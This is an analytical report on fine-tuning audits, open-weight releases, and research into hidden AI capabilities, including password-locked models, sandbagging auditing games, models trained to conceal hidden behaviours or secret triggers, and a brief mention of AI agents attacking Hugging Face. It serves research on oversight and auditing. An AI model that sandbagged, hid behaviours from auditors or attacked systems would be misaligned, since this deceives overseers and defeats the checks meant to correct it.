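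Shenoy and colleagues tested the add-on on nine covertly fine-tuned models of a kind it had not been trained on. Over five runs per model, it identified the harmful behaviour 57.8% of the time, and it succeeded at least once on seven of the nine. This figure isn't comparable with Egler and colleagues' 56.2%, because Shenoy and colleagues counted a run as a success if any of five guesses was right. Their test also included no harmless models, so it has no false alarm rate. In a separate test for models that hide their abilities, the add-on reported such behaviour in 33.0% of responses from two models that did this and in 15.8% from similar models that did not, so a provider that acted on single responses would accuse many innocent customers.

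Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, examine only the weights. Their method, TRACE, starts with the change that fine-tuning made, ΔW = W_after − W_before. The researchers also train reference models on harmful answers, on refusals and on ordinary tasks. They call the average change from harmful training μ_C and the average from the other two kinds μ_N, then look for the non-negative numbers γ_C and γ_N that best fit

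ΔW ≈ γ_C μ_C + γ_N μ_N.

The score is s = γ_C / (γ_C + γ_N), leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If γ_C is 0.2 and γ_N is 0.6, the score is 0.25. The score rises with the share of training examples that were harmful, but a score of 0.25 doesn't mean that a quarter of them were. Across 760 variants of four small models, the rank correlation between the score and that share was at least 0.986 for each model.

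To test whether the score reflected only the presence of harmful questions in the training data, the researchers trained pairs of variants on identical questions, with harmful answers for one and refusals for the other. TRACE separated them with an AUROC of 0.988. AUROC is the probability that a harmful variant scores higher than a harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In three other settings, its AUROC was between 0.911 and 1.000.

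A provider already has both sets of weights, so it could run TRACE without reading a customer's data or conversations, which would suit firms with confidential material. But Bao and colleagues took their harmful examples from public collections of openly harmful answers, and TRACE may miss attacks built to look harmless, like those in the auditor study. AUROC also doesn't measure how many harmful variants a provider would catch at an acceptable false alarm rate.

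Results for methods that detect harmful training may not hold in other researchers' tests. *CANARY* (2026), which looks for signs of such training in a model's internal state, reports no detectable signal from harmless or random training. When Bao and colleagues tried CANARY on their own variants, it scored only 0.66 to 0.73. They were testing a rival to their own method, so their figures also need independent confirmation.

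*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes an audit for biases planted in particular tasks, and shows how an ordinary customer can trigger a false alarm. In three runs on 48 clean models, the audit flagged one, two and one of them, or 2.8% of all checks. Three of the four alarms came from a model trained to turn tables into sentences. It used the word "record" in nearly every answer, which looked like a planted bias because the original model never used it. Fine-tuning is meant to create new habits, so an auditor that doesn't know what the customer wanted will sometimes mistake an intended change for tampering.

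### Which models customers can still fine-tune

OpenAI does not offer self-service fine-tuning for its strongest models. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* listed only GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions, and *Reinforcement fine-tuning* listed only o4-mini. All four models came out in 2025, before GPT-5.

OpenAI is also closing its fine-tuning service. Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026, and those that had not recently used a fine-tuned model lost it on 2 July. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 14 January, along with customers' variants of them, so a variant trained on the last possible day would normally be usable for little more than a week. By mid-November, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini no longer appeared on OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns, which suggests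 that OpenAI had already shut them down.

The May rule also works as a crude identity check. A newly created fraudulent account can't start a job, so an attacker would need to take over an established customer's account. That makes repeated attempts much harder, even if the auditor is no better.

OpenAI's timetable doesn't apply to other providers. In May 2026, Microsoft still offered fine-tuning to customers with an Azure subscription. Anthropic's 2024 fine-tuning offer, which Egler and colleagues mention, covered Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, through Amazon's cloud service. OpenAI's notices apply only to self-service fine-tuning, so the company may still make private arrangements with large customers.

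Fine-tuning is therefore a poor way to extract the restricted capabilities of OpenAI's newest models. A GPT-4.1 variant without refusals can provide only the knowledge already in GPT-4.1, and an extractor may be able to get as much from a newer open-weight model. The gain would be small by Brammer's standard of counterfactual possession.

### What ordinary users lose

OpenAI's notice gives no reason for closing its fine-tuning service and doesn't mention misuse. A year earlier, OpenAI had recommended fine-tuning to businesses as the "tailored option". Tessl, a software company, attributes the closure to newer models that need less fine-tuning. If Tessl is right, the security benefit is a side effect, and the closure isn't evidence that extraction through fine-tuning was common.

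Better models will replace much, but not all, of what customers used fine-tuning for. OpenAI's *Model optimization* lists these benefits of fine-tuning: shorter prompts, training on private data without including it in every request, and teaching a small, cheap model to do one job well. A stronger general model doesn't automatically provide any of them. Microsoft gives the example of DraftWise, a legal technology company that fine-tuned models on its own legal data to draft and review contracts. In *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a customer who creates fictional characters says that prompts and retrieved documents cannot keep a personality consistent.

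Customers also lose work they have paid for. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one customer asks whether the money spent on a GPT-4.1 mini variant was wasted. Microsoft extended support for fine-tuned GPT-4o models on Azure because some customers didn't have time to retrain and test replacements. OpenAI says some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown date, but this is more likely to help large firms than small ones.

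Safety researchers will lose a place to test defences. Egler and colleagues created all 13 of their variants through OpenAI's service, and outside teams will not be able to repeat that work there after 6 January. A sensible compromise would be to keep fine-tuning available to verified researchers and established firms, while auditing each job and monitoring later use. Otherwise, people who still need a custom model can fine-tune an open-weight one, which no provider monitors.

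## Open-weight models and freely usable outputs

People who download an open-weight model can fine-tune it, and they can also use its outputs to train a different model. Thinking Machines, an American AI laboratory, trained its first model, Inkling, partly on data from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model made by Moonshot. Inkling was released on 15 July 2026. Anthropic accuses Moonshot of covertly distilling Claude. If open models can meet the demand for outputs to train on, fewer people should need to extract anything from closed models.

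### What Inkling took from Kimi K2.5

Thinking Machines used synthetic data from "open-weights models including Kimi K2.5" at the start of post-training, the phase that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. According to the company's announcement, *Inkling*, it first trained the model from scratch on 45 trillion tokens, then fine-tuned it on the synthetic data. Reinforcement learning followed, with more than 30 million attempts at tasks, and took most of the computing power. News reports disagree about when the company used the synthetic data. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) places it in the "final training phase", while The Indian Express' *What is Thinking Machines’ first AI model ‘Inkling’* mentions pre-training.

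The fine-tuning step may have contributed substantially to Inkling even though Thinking Machines says it accounted for a small fraction of the computing. Javaheri and colleagues found that distillation widens the range of problems a student model can sometimes solve, which gives reinforcement learning more to work with. Measuring how much Kimi K2.5's data helped Inkling would require a version trained without it, which Thinking Machines has not published. According to The Indian Express, the company told reporters that its next model would use only its own post-training data, so it may have needed Kimi mainly to get started.

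### What the licences allow

Moonshot published Kimi K2.5's weights in January 2026 under a modified MIT licence, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *Kimi K2.5*. The standard MIT licence lets people use, copy, change and sell software. Moonshot added a condition that a commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K2.5". A reader quotes this clause in the discussion thread *Kimi Released Kimi K2.5, Open-Source Visual SOTA-Agentic Model*. A forum post is a weak source for a legal text, but Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, quotes the same clause from the licence of the earlier Kimi K2.

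Neither the MIT licence nor Moonshot's added condition mentions outputs. Thinking Machines could train on them because nothing prohibited it, though no clause expressly allowed distillation. Moonshot's condition also covers "derivative works", and it is debatable whether a model trained on another model's outputs is one. Even if it is, Thinking Machines would only have to credit Moonshot on screen, and only once its product became very large.

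Other licences impose more conditions. One MiniMax licence, recorded in ScanCode LicenseDB, covers products that use the company's model materials, "including another AI model", and requires anyone who distributes such a product to include a copy of the agreement. Willison notes that Moonshot changed its terms for Kimi K3. A company that relies on one model's outputs therefore can't assume it may use the next model's in the same way.

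Inkling is licensed under Apache 2.0, another permissive software licence, according to Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026). In its announcement, Thinking Machines recommends a smaller version, Inkling-Small, for generating synthetic data for other models. Anthropic and OpenAI prohibit comparable use of their models' outputs.

### Open use and covert collection

Because Kimi's weights are open, Thinking Machines could get the model's outputs without false identities, and Moonshot could not have cut off its access. Anyone running the weights can read the model's full reasoning, which distillers of closed models have to reconstruct or steal. Thinking Machines could also say publicly what it had done. The covert campaigns against Claude, by contrast, involved fraudulent accounts and sometimes other people's private data.

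The distinction is less clear if an open model's developer got some of its training data covertly. The US agencies date Moonshot's distillation back to mid-2025, before Moonshot released K2.5. If Moonshot used Claude's outputs to train K2.5, Inkling may have learned from Claude indirectly, through K2.5 outputs that Thinking Machines was free to use. There is no public evidence that this happened, but one covert campaign could supply many laboratories in this way. A count of extraction based on fraudulent accounts would miss all the laboratories that never opened one.

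### The case for wide release

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is a letter urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models. By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it, including Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the debut of Kimi K3, which performed almost as well as leading American models, prompted the letter.

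Besides defending open models as cheap and convenient, the signatories write that "openness may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security". In their view, closed models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect, whereas a large community can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. They also argue that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability.

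Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* gives examples of work done with open-weight models. Researchers learned how shallow trained refusals are because they could study open weights directly. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss into classifiers that check content against a written policy. The team that won the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the American defence research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws. The refusal research is the best of these examples because it required access to a model's internals. A hosted fine-tuning service could support much of the other work. However, OpenAI's decision to close its service shows that customers can lose that access.

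The letter's other main argument is that relying on closed models leaves "critical technology in the hands of a few providers" and creates single points of failure. Anthropic's customers had experienced this a month earlier, when they lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Users who have downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it even if it is later withdrawn.

Microsoft and the other signatories defend distillation as a widely used technique and want targeted legal and commercial measures against "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models". They do not claim that open release reduces covert extraction, but that follows naturally from their position. A start-up that can train on Kimi's outputs for the price of running the model has little reason to risk a ban or a lawsuit by training on Claude's.

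The signatories have commercial interests in this. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers, and OpenAI signed while keeping its strongest models closed. Anthropic, the most prominent company that did not sign, has the opposite interest because it sells access to closed models.

### Removable safeguards and irreversible release

If covert extraction attempts fall after an open release, that may be only because people no longer need permission. The capability has still spread to more people than a covert campaign would have reached.

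The letter concedes that "once released, the weights are beyond the original developer's control", and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Thinking Machines adds that a developer cannot treat refusals as a "durable safeguard", because users can fine-tune them away. On FORTRESS, a test of whether models refuse requests about weapons and violence, Inkling scored 78.0% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 36.0%. That difference matters to an ordinary business installing one of them, but hardly at all to somebody who plans to remove the refusals.

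Three days after the letter was published, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied with *Our position on open-weights models*. He writes that Anthropic wants governments to stop industrial-scale distillation and require safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, but does not want a ban on open-weight models. He doubts that wide access will always help defenders more than attackers. He worries, for example, that a capable model could help someone weaponise a dangerous virus quickly, while producing and distributing a defence would take years.

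This is a good objection to extending the software argument to everything. A programmer can often patch a flaw within hours of learning about it, but nobody can protect a population from a new virus that quickly. The objection is weaker against open release in general, and Amodei does not use it that way. He wants each model tested to determine where the balance lies.

Thinking Machines tested Inkling in roughly this way before release. It commissioned four outside organisations to examine the model, and it also fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests. Thinking Machines reports that those versions gave no more help with chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber tasks than existing open-weight models could. This comparison applies Brammer's counterfactual possession to a release decision, and it is a reasonable standard for a model well behind the frontier.

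The standard has a weakness when many developers apply it in turn, because each new release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose that ten successive models each made a harmful project 5% more likely to succeed than the one before. Each step might look immaterial, but together they would raise the chance of success by 63%. Thinking Machines accepts that its approach will have to change as its models get closer to the frontier, but it has not yet said what evidence would stop a release.

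Cost only slightly limits who can run these models. According to the Thinking Machines model card, Inkling at full precision needs about two terabytes of graphics memory, or eight of Nvidia's B300 chips. A compressed version fits on four. Few individuals own such machines, but anyone can rent them, and several companies host the model for customers. A hosting company can add filters and watch for misuse, but a customer who dislikes the filters can run the same weights elsewhere.

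### Staged release and filtered training data

Developers have options between keeping a model closed and publishing it at once. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* argues for tiers, with stricter conditions for more capable models. Thinking Machines proposes starting with limited access for defenders, then moving to monitored public access and hosted fine-tuning, and finally releasing downloadable weights if the evidence supports it. The company began releasing its next model in stages. According to its *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), it offered the model through its own service on 5 November and planned to publish the weights a week later, after outside safety testing. A week is long enough to cancel a release if testers find something alarming, but it gives defenders almost no time to fix anything.

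A developer could also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of an open model by filtering hazardous documents from its training data. Thinking Machines cites early work in which such filtering lowered scores on harmful tasks and left unrelated abilities intact. If that result holds up, a developer could publish a strong general model without publishing all the knowledge contained in a closed one. The company calls this an open question, partly because a capable model may be able to infer what the filter removed.

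Training on a closed model's harmless answers, as Kaunismaa and colleagues did, might also restore some of what the filter removed, though they did not test that. The method needs an open-weight model as the student, so better open models give extractors a better starting point. They also reduce the need to extract some capabilities from closed models.

### Whether open releases reduced attempts

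Nobody appears to have measured whether an open-weight release reduces extraction attempts on closed models. OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025. The largest campaigns that Anthropic has reported came later, in 2026, as did the July campaign against OpenAI's hidden reasoning. There is no visible drop in attempts, but the counts depend so heavily on detection that a modest drop could have gone unnoticed.

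The release of gpt-oss is also a poor test, because by 2026 the model was a weak substitute for the closed models that distillers wanted. Its free availability would not have stopped a laboratory trying to catch up with Claude Opus from distilling that model. In July, the testing company Artificial Analysis gave gpt-oss-120b, the larger version, 24 points on its general ability index. Inkling scored 41 and still trailed the best Chinese open models, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling*.

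Kimi K3 would be a better test, but its weights came out in late July, just as the periods covered by Anthropic's latest totals were ending. OpenAI acted against more distillers' accounts over the summer but does not give figures for the weeks before and after the release.

The limited evidence suggests that open models do little to deter the largest extractors. Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu publish some of the strongest open-weight models, so they already have what an open release offers, and they distil closed models to gain capabilities beyond that. If the US agencies are right that Moonshot distilled gpt-oss-20b, it used that open model in addition to closed ones.

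Ordinary customers did not always switch either. The dating-app studio and the life-science researchers whom Anthropic found using Claude through resellers could have used Kimi or Qwen without breaking any location rules, but they evidently thought Claude was worth the trouble. Anthropic's logs would not include anyone who tried Kimi and was satisfied, though, or a company like Thinking Machines that chose an open teacher from the start. Inkling shows that lawful distillation is practical for a serious laboratory, but it can't show that a covert campaign would have taken its place without open models.

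A developer could measure how an open release affects extraction attempts by running the same detector on its logs from before and after the release. It could then compare attempts to extract skills the open model matched with attempts to extract skills it did not. If open models replace extraction, attempts of the first kind should fall relative to the second, even if total attempts keep rising. Anthropic and OpenAI probably have the data for this, since both already classify what suspected distillers ask for.

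### What open models still lack

Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months overall. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months. Epoch AI's figure of seven months for the average gap between Chinese and American models is a separate comparison, although many of the leading open models are Chinese.

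How much ability a four-month lag represents depends on how fast closed models are improving. If the length of task a leading model can complete doubles every four months, open models with a four-month lag can complete tasks half as long, and those with a seven-month lag can complete tasks less than a third as long. If progress speeds up while the lag stays the same, open models fall further behind in ability.

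The gap also varies greatly by skill. The scores below come from the July Thinking Machines model card, which compares six open-weight models with three closed ones.

| Test | Best open-weight model | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 99.2% | 99.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91.1% | 94.1% |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 82.7% | 89.5% |
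| SWE-bench Pro (software problems) | 62.1% | 80.0% |
| SimpleQA Verified (factual recall) | 57.0% | 77.3% |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 81.4% | 77.1% |

Some of these scores come from the models' own developers, and the comparison omits Kimi K3. Mathematics scores are so close to the maximum that the test can hardly separate the models. Still, the pattern fits what distillers have been collecting. They have little reason to open thousands of fraudulent accounts for competition mathematics that an open model does almost as well. The gap in software work is about 18 points, and according to Anthropic, MiniMax and Moonshot mostly sought coding and agentic work from Claude. They may have wanted those skills because customers pay for them, but that demand would also give them more reason to close the gap.

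Later open models narrowed the gap but did not close it. In November, Thinking Machines reported results from a test of rewriting programs to run faster on graphics chips. Kimi K3, an open model, solved an average of 55.75 of the 69 tasks, while GPT-6 Astra, a closed model released about two months after K3, solved 63. Each new closed model gives distillers capabilities that open models lack, which would explain why MiniMax quickly switched to a new Claude model.

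The lag also limits how long a developer can keep a capability restricted. If the UK AI Security Institute's range applied to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, open models would have matched its cyber skills between August and November. An average lag may not hold for an unusually large advance, and Anthropic predicted in June that competitors would need another 6 to 12 months. Once an open model matches a restricted one, an extractor can download the open model and remove its refusals, so the developer of the closed model will see fewer attempts to extract the capability.

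## Capabilities that published outputs do not show

Outsiders know a closed model almost entirely through its outputs, since they can't examine its weights as they can with an open model. If a skill never appears in those outputs, the model may lack it, or nobody may have sent a prompt that brings it out.

### What wide use reveals

If a behaviour appears in response to a share p of prompts, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent prompts is

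1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Each prompt has a 1 − p chance of not producing the behaviour, so the chance that none of n prompts produces it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The table shows this chance for a behaviour that appears once in a million prompts on average.

| Prompts | Chance of at least one appearance |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | About 10% |
| 1 million | About 63% |
| 3 million | About 95% |

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) notes that safety tests typically contain hundreds to thousands of prompts, while deployed models answer billions a day. A test of that size would almost certainly miss a one-in-a-million behaviour, but a product that answers a billion prompts a day would produce it about 1,000 times in that day. Somebody still has to recognise the behaviour, and a user who gets one odd answer can't see that hundreds of others got something similar. The developer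 can, if it keeps records and knows what to search for.

The absence of a behaviour from a sample of outputs doesn't prove that the model never produces it. If the behaviour never appears in responses to 3 million prompts, its rate is probably below one in a million for similar prompts, but it could be higher for others.

Jones and colleagues try to predict rare behaviour before release. They measure how likely each test prompt is to produce a harmful answer, even if the model doesn't give one during the test. The highest of these probabilities rise in a fairly regular way as the number of prompts grows. If Q(n) is the probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, the researchers convert it to a score ψ(n) = −log(−log Q(n)) and fit the line

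log(1/n) = aψ(n) + b

to the ten highest scores. They then extend the line to much larger n. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is accurate enough for a warning, though it assumes that real users' prompts resemble the test prompts.

Most of these experiments used token probabilities, which developers have but now share less freely. Without them, a researcher would have to send the same prompt millions of times to measure the probability of a one-in-a-million output. Restricting access to probabilities made models harder to copy but also made this kind of outside testing more expensive.

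People who want a particular behaviour also look for prompts that make it more likely, so p is not fixed. METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, warned that it is hard to put an upper limit on what clever prompting can achieve, and that users of a widely deployed model may try many approaches.

### Behaviour behind a secret trigger

Ordinary use may never expose a behaviour that depends on a secret trigger. Suppose a model shows a skill only when the prompt contains a particular string of eight random letters and digits. There are about 218 trillion such strings if capitals count separately. Ordinary users don't try to guess the string, and even a billion prompts, each with a different guess, would have only about a 1 in 218,000 chance of including it.

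An access tier hides a capability much as a password does, except that a user's permissions unlock it. Someone who sent Fable 5 millions of high-risk cyber requests would learn little about Mythos 5, because Fable's classifiers divert such requests to Opus 4.8. The public knows roughly what Mythos can do because Anthropic publishes the model's scores.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an auditor could recover a model's hidden skill without the password that unlocks it. The researchers fine-tuned each model to answer as well as it could when the prompt contained the password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. In the programming experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model imitated the poor answers of a 1-billion-parameter one. The researchers then fine-tuned the locked models again on good answers,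 without the password.

For tasks that required long answers, such as programs or worked mathematical solutions, training on a single good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance. One example can't teach a model to program, so the training must have brought out a skill that was already there. Training on one area of mathematics also unlocked the others, even when the researchers had locked each area with a different password.

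The method did less well in several situations:

- Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, probably because an answer of one letter gives the model little to learn from.
- On code critiques, where the model explains why a program is wrong, training helped quickly but never restored the full skill.
- Demonstrations from a weaker model left the locked model below its hidden ability, however many the researchers used.
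- Reinforcement learning, which needed no demonstrations, recovered most of the programming skill but failed on mathematics when the locked model was too poor to find correct solutions that training could strengthen.

Weak demonstrations are the most worrying problem for safety tests. If a model's hidden skill exceeds that of every available expert, nobody can write a good demonstration of it. Greenblatt and colleagues say this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which brought out the model's skills by training it on answers from an earlier Claude.

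These models were small by today's standards, and the locks were fairly shallow. In a toy experiment, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked by later fine-tuning. The researchers also did not study the case where a developer deliberately makes its model resist further training.

### Auditing games

Greenblatt and colleagues knew which skills they had hidden, whereas in an auditing game one team plants a behaviour in a model and another team has to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, in which three of four teams detected a model's hidden objective. The model had learned to exploit flaws in how training scored its answers, and had also been trained to conceal this.

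*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder task set at the UK AI Security Institute. Sandbagging means hiding one's true ability, as when a model deliberately scores badly on a safety test. A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests, and a blue team had to identify the underperforming ones.

| Phase | What the blue team could use | Time | Models classified correctly |
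|---|---|---|---|
| One | Outputs and the models' internal states | 160 person-hours | 1 of 5 |
| Two | The same, plus training | 80 person-hours | 2 of 5 |

In phase one, the blue team missed one of the underperforming models and accused all three honest ones. It judged only one of the five models correctly, while tossing a coin for each would give 2.5 correct answers on average. One of the honest models was a copy of an ordinary small model that the red team had padded to look larger, so the blue team expected more ability and found its mistakes suspicious. Judging a model by its outputs is difficult because a weak model and a strong model that convincingly imitates it give much the same answers.

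Probes of the models' internal states helped somewhat. They correctly indicated deception in one of the underperforming models, but they also reacted to harmless habits the red team had planted, such as double negatives. The blue team didn't trust the probes enough to act on them.

Training was much better at recovering hidden skill. Training on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored the full performance of both underperforming models, although the researchers established this for one model only after the game, because the blue team had run out of time. But training also raised the scores of some honest models, in one case by 10 percentage points on a science test, so a rise did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. The size of the rise also did not show how much a model had hidden. One underperformer gained about 35 points from training on a task where giving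 it its password raised its score by only 13.

Taylor and colleagues recommend that, for now, developers train models on the test tasks to remove any sandbagging. This makes sense because decisions about safeguards depend on what a model can do, whatever the reason for its earlier low score. But the evidence comes from one blue team and ten models, including five simpler ones in a trial game where the team could mostly detect sandbagging by reading outputs. The red team also trained its models directly to underperform. A dishonest developer might do the same, but a model that began to sandbag without being trained to could be easier or harder to catch.

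### Comparing tools on 56 models

Human auditing games are slow, and a team cannot play again once it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human team with an AI agent and built 56 models for it to investigate. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations, and was trained not to admit it. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It then made ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if any was right.

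With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a second model write many varied prompts in an unusual format. Without the second model, the same format gave no improvement, partly because the agent did not use the format in two thirds of the runs.

Tools that read or altered a model's internal state did worse than the best prompting tools. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by an average of nearly 4 percentage points on models trained more strongly against confessing. The experiment does not establish why, though the researchers suggest that noisy tools can distract the agent from better lines of enquiry. These results count against assuming that deeper access automatically produces a better audit, although a more capable investigator might use the same signals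 better.

In one of the hidden behaviours, which is close to a secret trigger, a model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this, and none of the internal tools helped. One prompting tool led the agent to the answer in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, because the model's own text revealed the kind of user it had learned to treat differently. An auditor may therefore find some triggers without guessing blindly. A random password would probably be harder to find, but none of the 14 behaviours depended on one.

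Success rates also depended on how the researchers had trained the model, averaging 51.3% across all tools for the easiest group and 22.2% for the hardest. Nobody knows which group a future commercial model would resemble. All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, so the experiment could not measure false alarms, which were the blue team's main problem in the sandbagging game. Most of the behaviours are tendencies rather than skills, so the results are only indirect evidence about finding a hidden capability.

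### Techniques that auditors and extractors share

Much of what helps an auditor would also help an extractor. Fine-tuning brings out skills that ordinary prompts don't, whether an auditor or an extractor does it, which is partly why the audits of customers' fine-tuning jobs described earlier exist. Unusual prompts can help an auditor expose a hidden behaviour or help an extractor get past a refusal, and token probabilities can help an auditor forecast rare behaviour or help an extractor copy part of a model.

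An extractor's job is in one respect easier than that of the blue team in the sandbagging game. The blue team had to decide whether each model was hiding something, and benign improvements misled it. An extractor only wants the skill, so it doesn't matter whether training uncovers something hidden or improves the model. By that standard, training succeeded on both underperforming models, even though the blue team misjudged three of the five models.

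People trying to extract a restricted capability are at a disadvantage when they lack good demonstrations of it. A developer testing for dangerous chemistry can hire experts to write correct answers, but somebody who wants a chemical weapon usually cannot. In the password experiments, poor demonstrations restored only part of the hidden skill. Somebody seeking a weapon also has to know that the model has the skill. An auditor who publishes the discovery of a hidden capability removes this second obstacle, so there is a case for delaying some details until the developer has added a safeguard.

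Giving auditors access also creates risks. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to prepare a cyberattack, and that leaked notes on a safeguard's weaknesses would help attackers. They consider leaks unlikely and think precautions common in other industries would reduce most of the risk.

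Attackers also target organizations that evaluate models. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they did not reach any sensitive information. METR (2026) had described its precautions in February, including physical security keys for logging in, approved devices for most services, and limits that let researchers read transcripts only from models they have permission to study.

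### What outside researchers ask for

For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) interviewed AI researchers about the access they needed. Some had dropped projects because they could not study the most capable models closely enough. Others could measure what a model did but could not explain it, because they knew too little about how its developer had trained it. Ordinary prompting was enough for many evaluations at the time, but the researchers expected future models to require more.

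Bucknall and Trager propose a research API for trusted users. It would show token scores, allow fine-tuning, provide related models for comparison and keep old versions available so that others could repeat experiments. OpenAI's closure of its fine-tuning service reduces this kind of access.

Charnock and colleagues define three levels of access for testing dangerous capabilities.

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | Information they receive | When it might be suitable |
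|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read outputs | Minimal | Minor updates or low risk |
| AL2 | Also see token probabilities and some internal states, and fine-tune | Substantial | Large gains in capability |
| AL3 | Also examine and change internal states, and design their own training | Comprehensive | Step changes in capability, or release decisions that depend on the results |

Output-only access can go well beyond what the public gets. Charnock and colleagues include in it helpful-only models, unsummarised reasoning and the ability to switch off classifiers. Access to unsummarised reasoning would let outsiders check reasoning summaries again, as they could before developers hid the original text. Charnock and colleagues still consider prompting alone unreliable for finding backdoors, which are behaviours set off by a hidden trigger. The password experiments support this, because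 prompts without the password showed only the weaker model's performance.

The time evaluators have with a model matters as much as their technical access. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. A week is enough to run existing tests but leaves little time to design new ones or repeat a failed one.

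Developers can give evaluators deep access without handing over a model's weights. Evaluators could send their analyses to the developer's servers and receive only the results, or work on the developer's premises. Charnock and colleagues also suggest accounts that expire automatically, logs of what each evaluator opened, and access only to the files a task requires. Encryption methods could in principle let an evaluator analyse a model without seeing it, but they are still inefficient for large computations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes graded assurance levels for whole companies as well as individual models.

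### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026 both companies announced formal programmes for outside evaluators to work with their internal systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings on risk, and METR may criticise the redactions publicly without revealing what they cover. If the redactions stay narrow, this is a reasonable way to publish an audit without also publishing instructions for extracting restricted capabilities.

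Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic plans three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest tier need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, started in that tier.

OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Depending on the task, they may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. Apollo will spend four months examining whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.

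Critics say these terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not yet on the approved list and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that OpenAI has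 not kept Altman's promise.

Contact with staff matters because even someone with a model's weights may not know which training run, odd result or internal complaint to investigate. Assessors also need time to read what they receive. Three outside researchers who investigated the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had six days on site, according to Mother Jones. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

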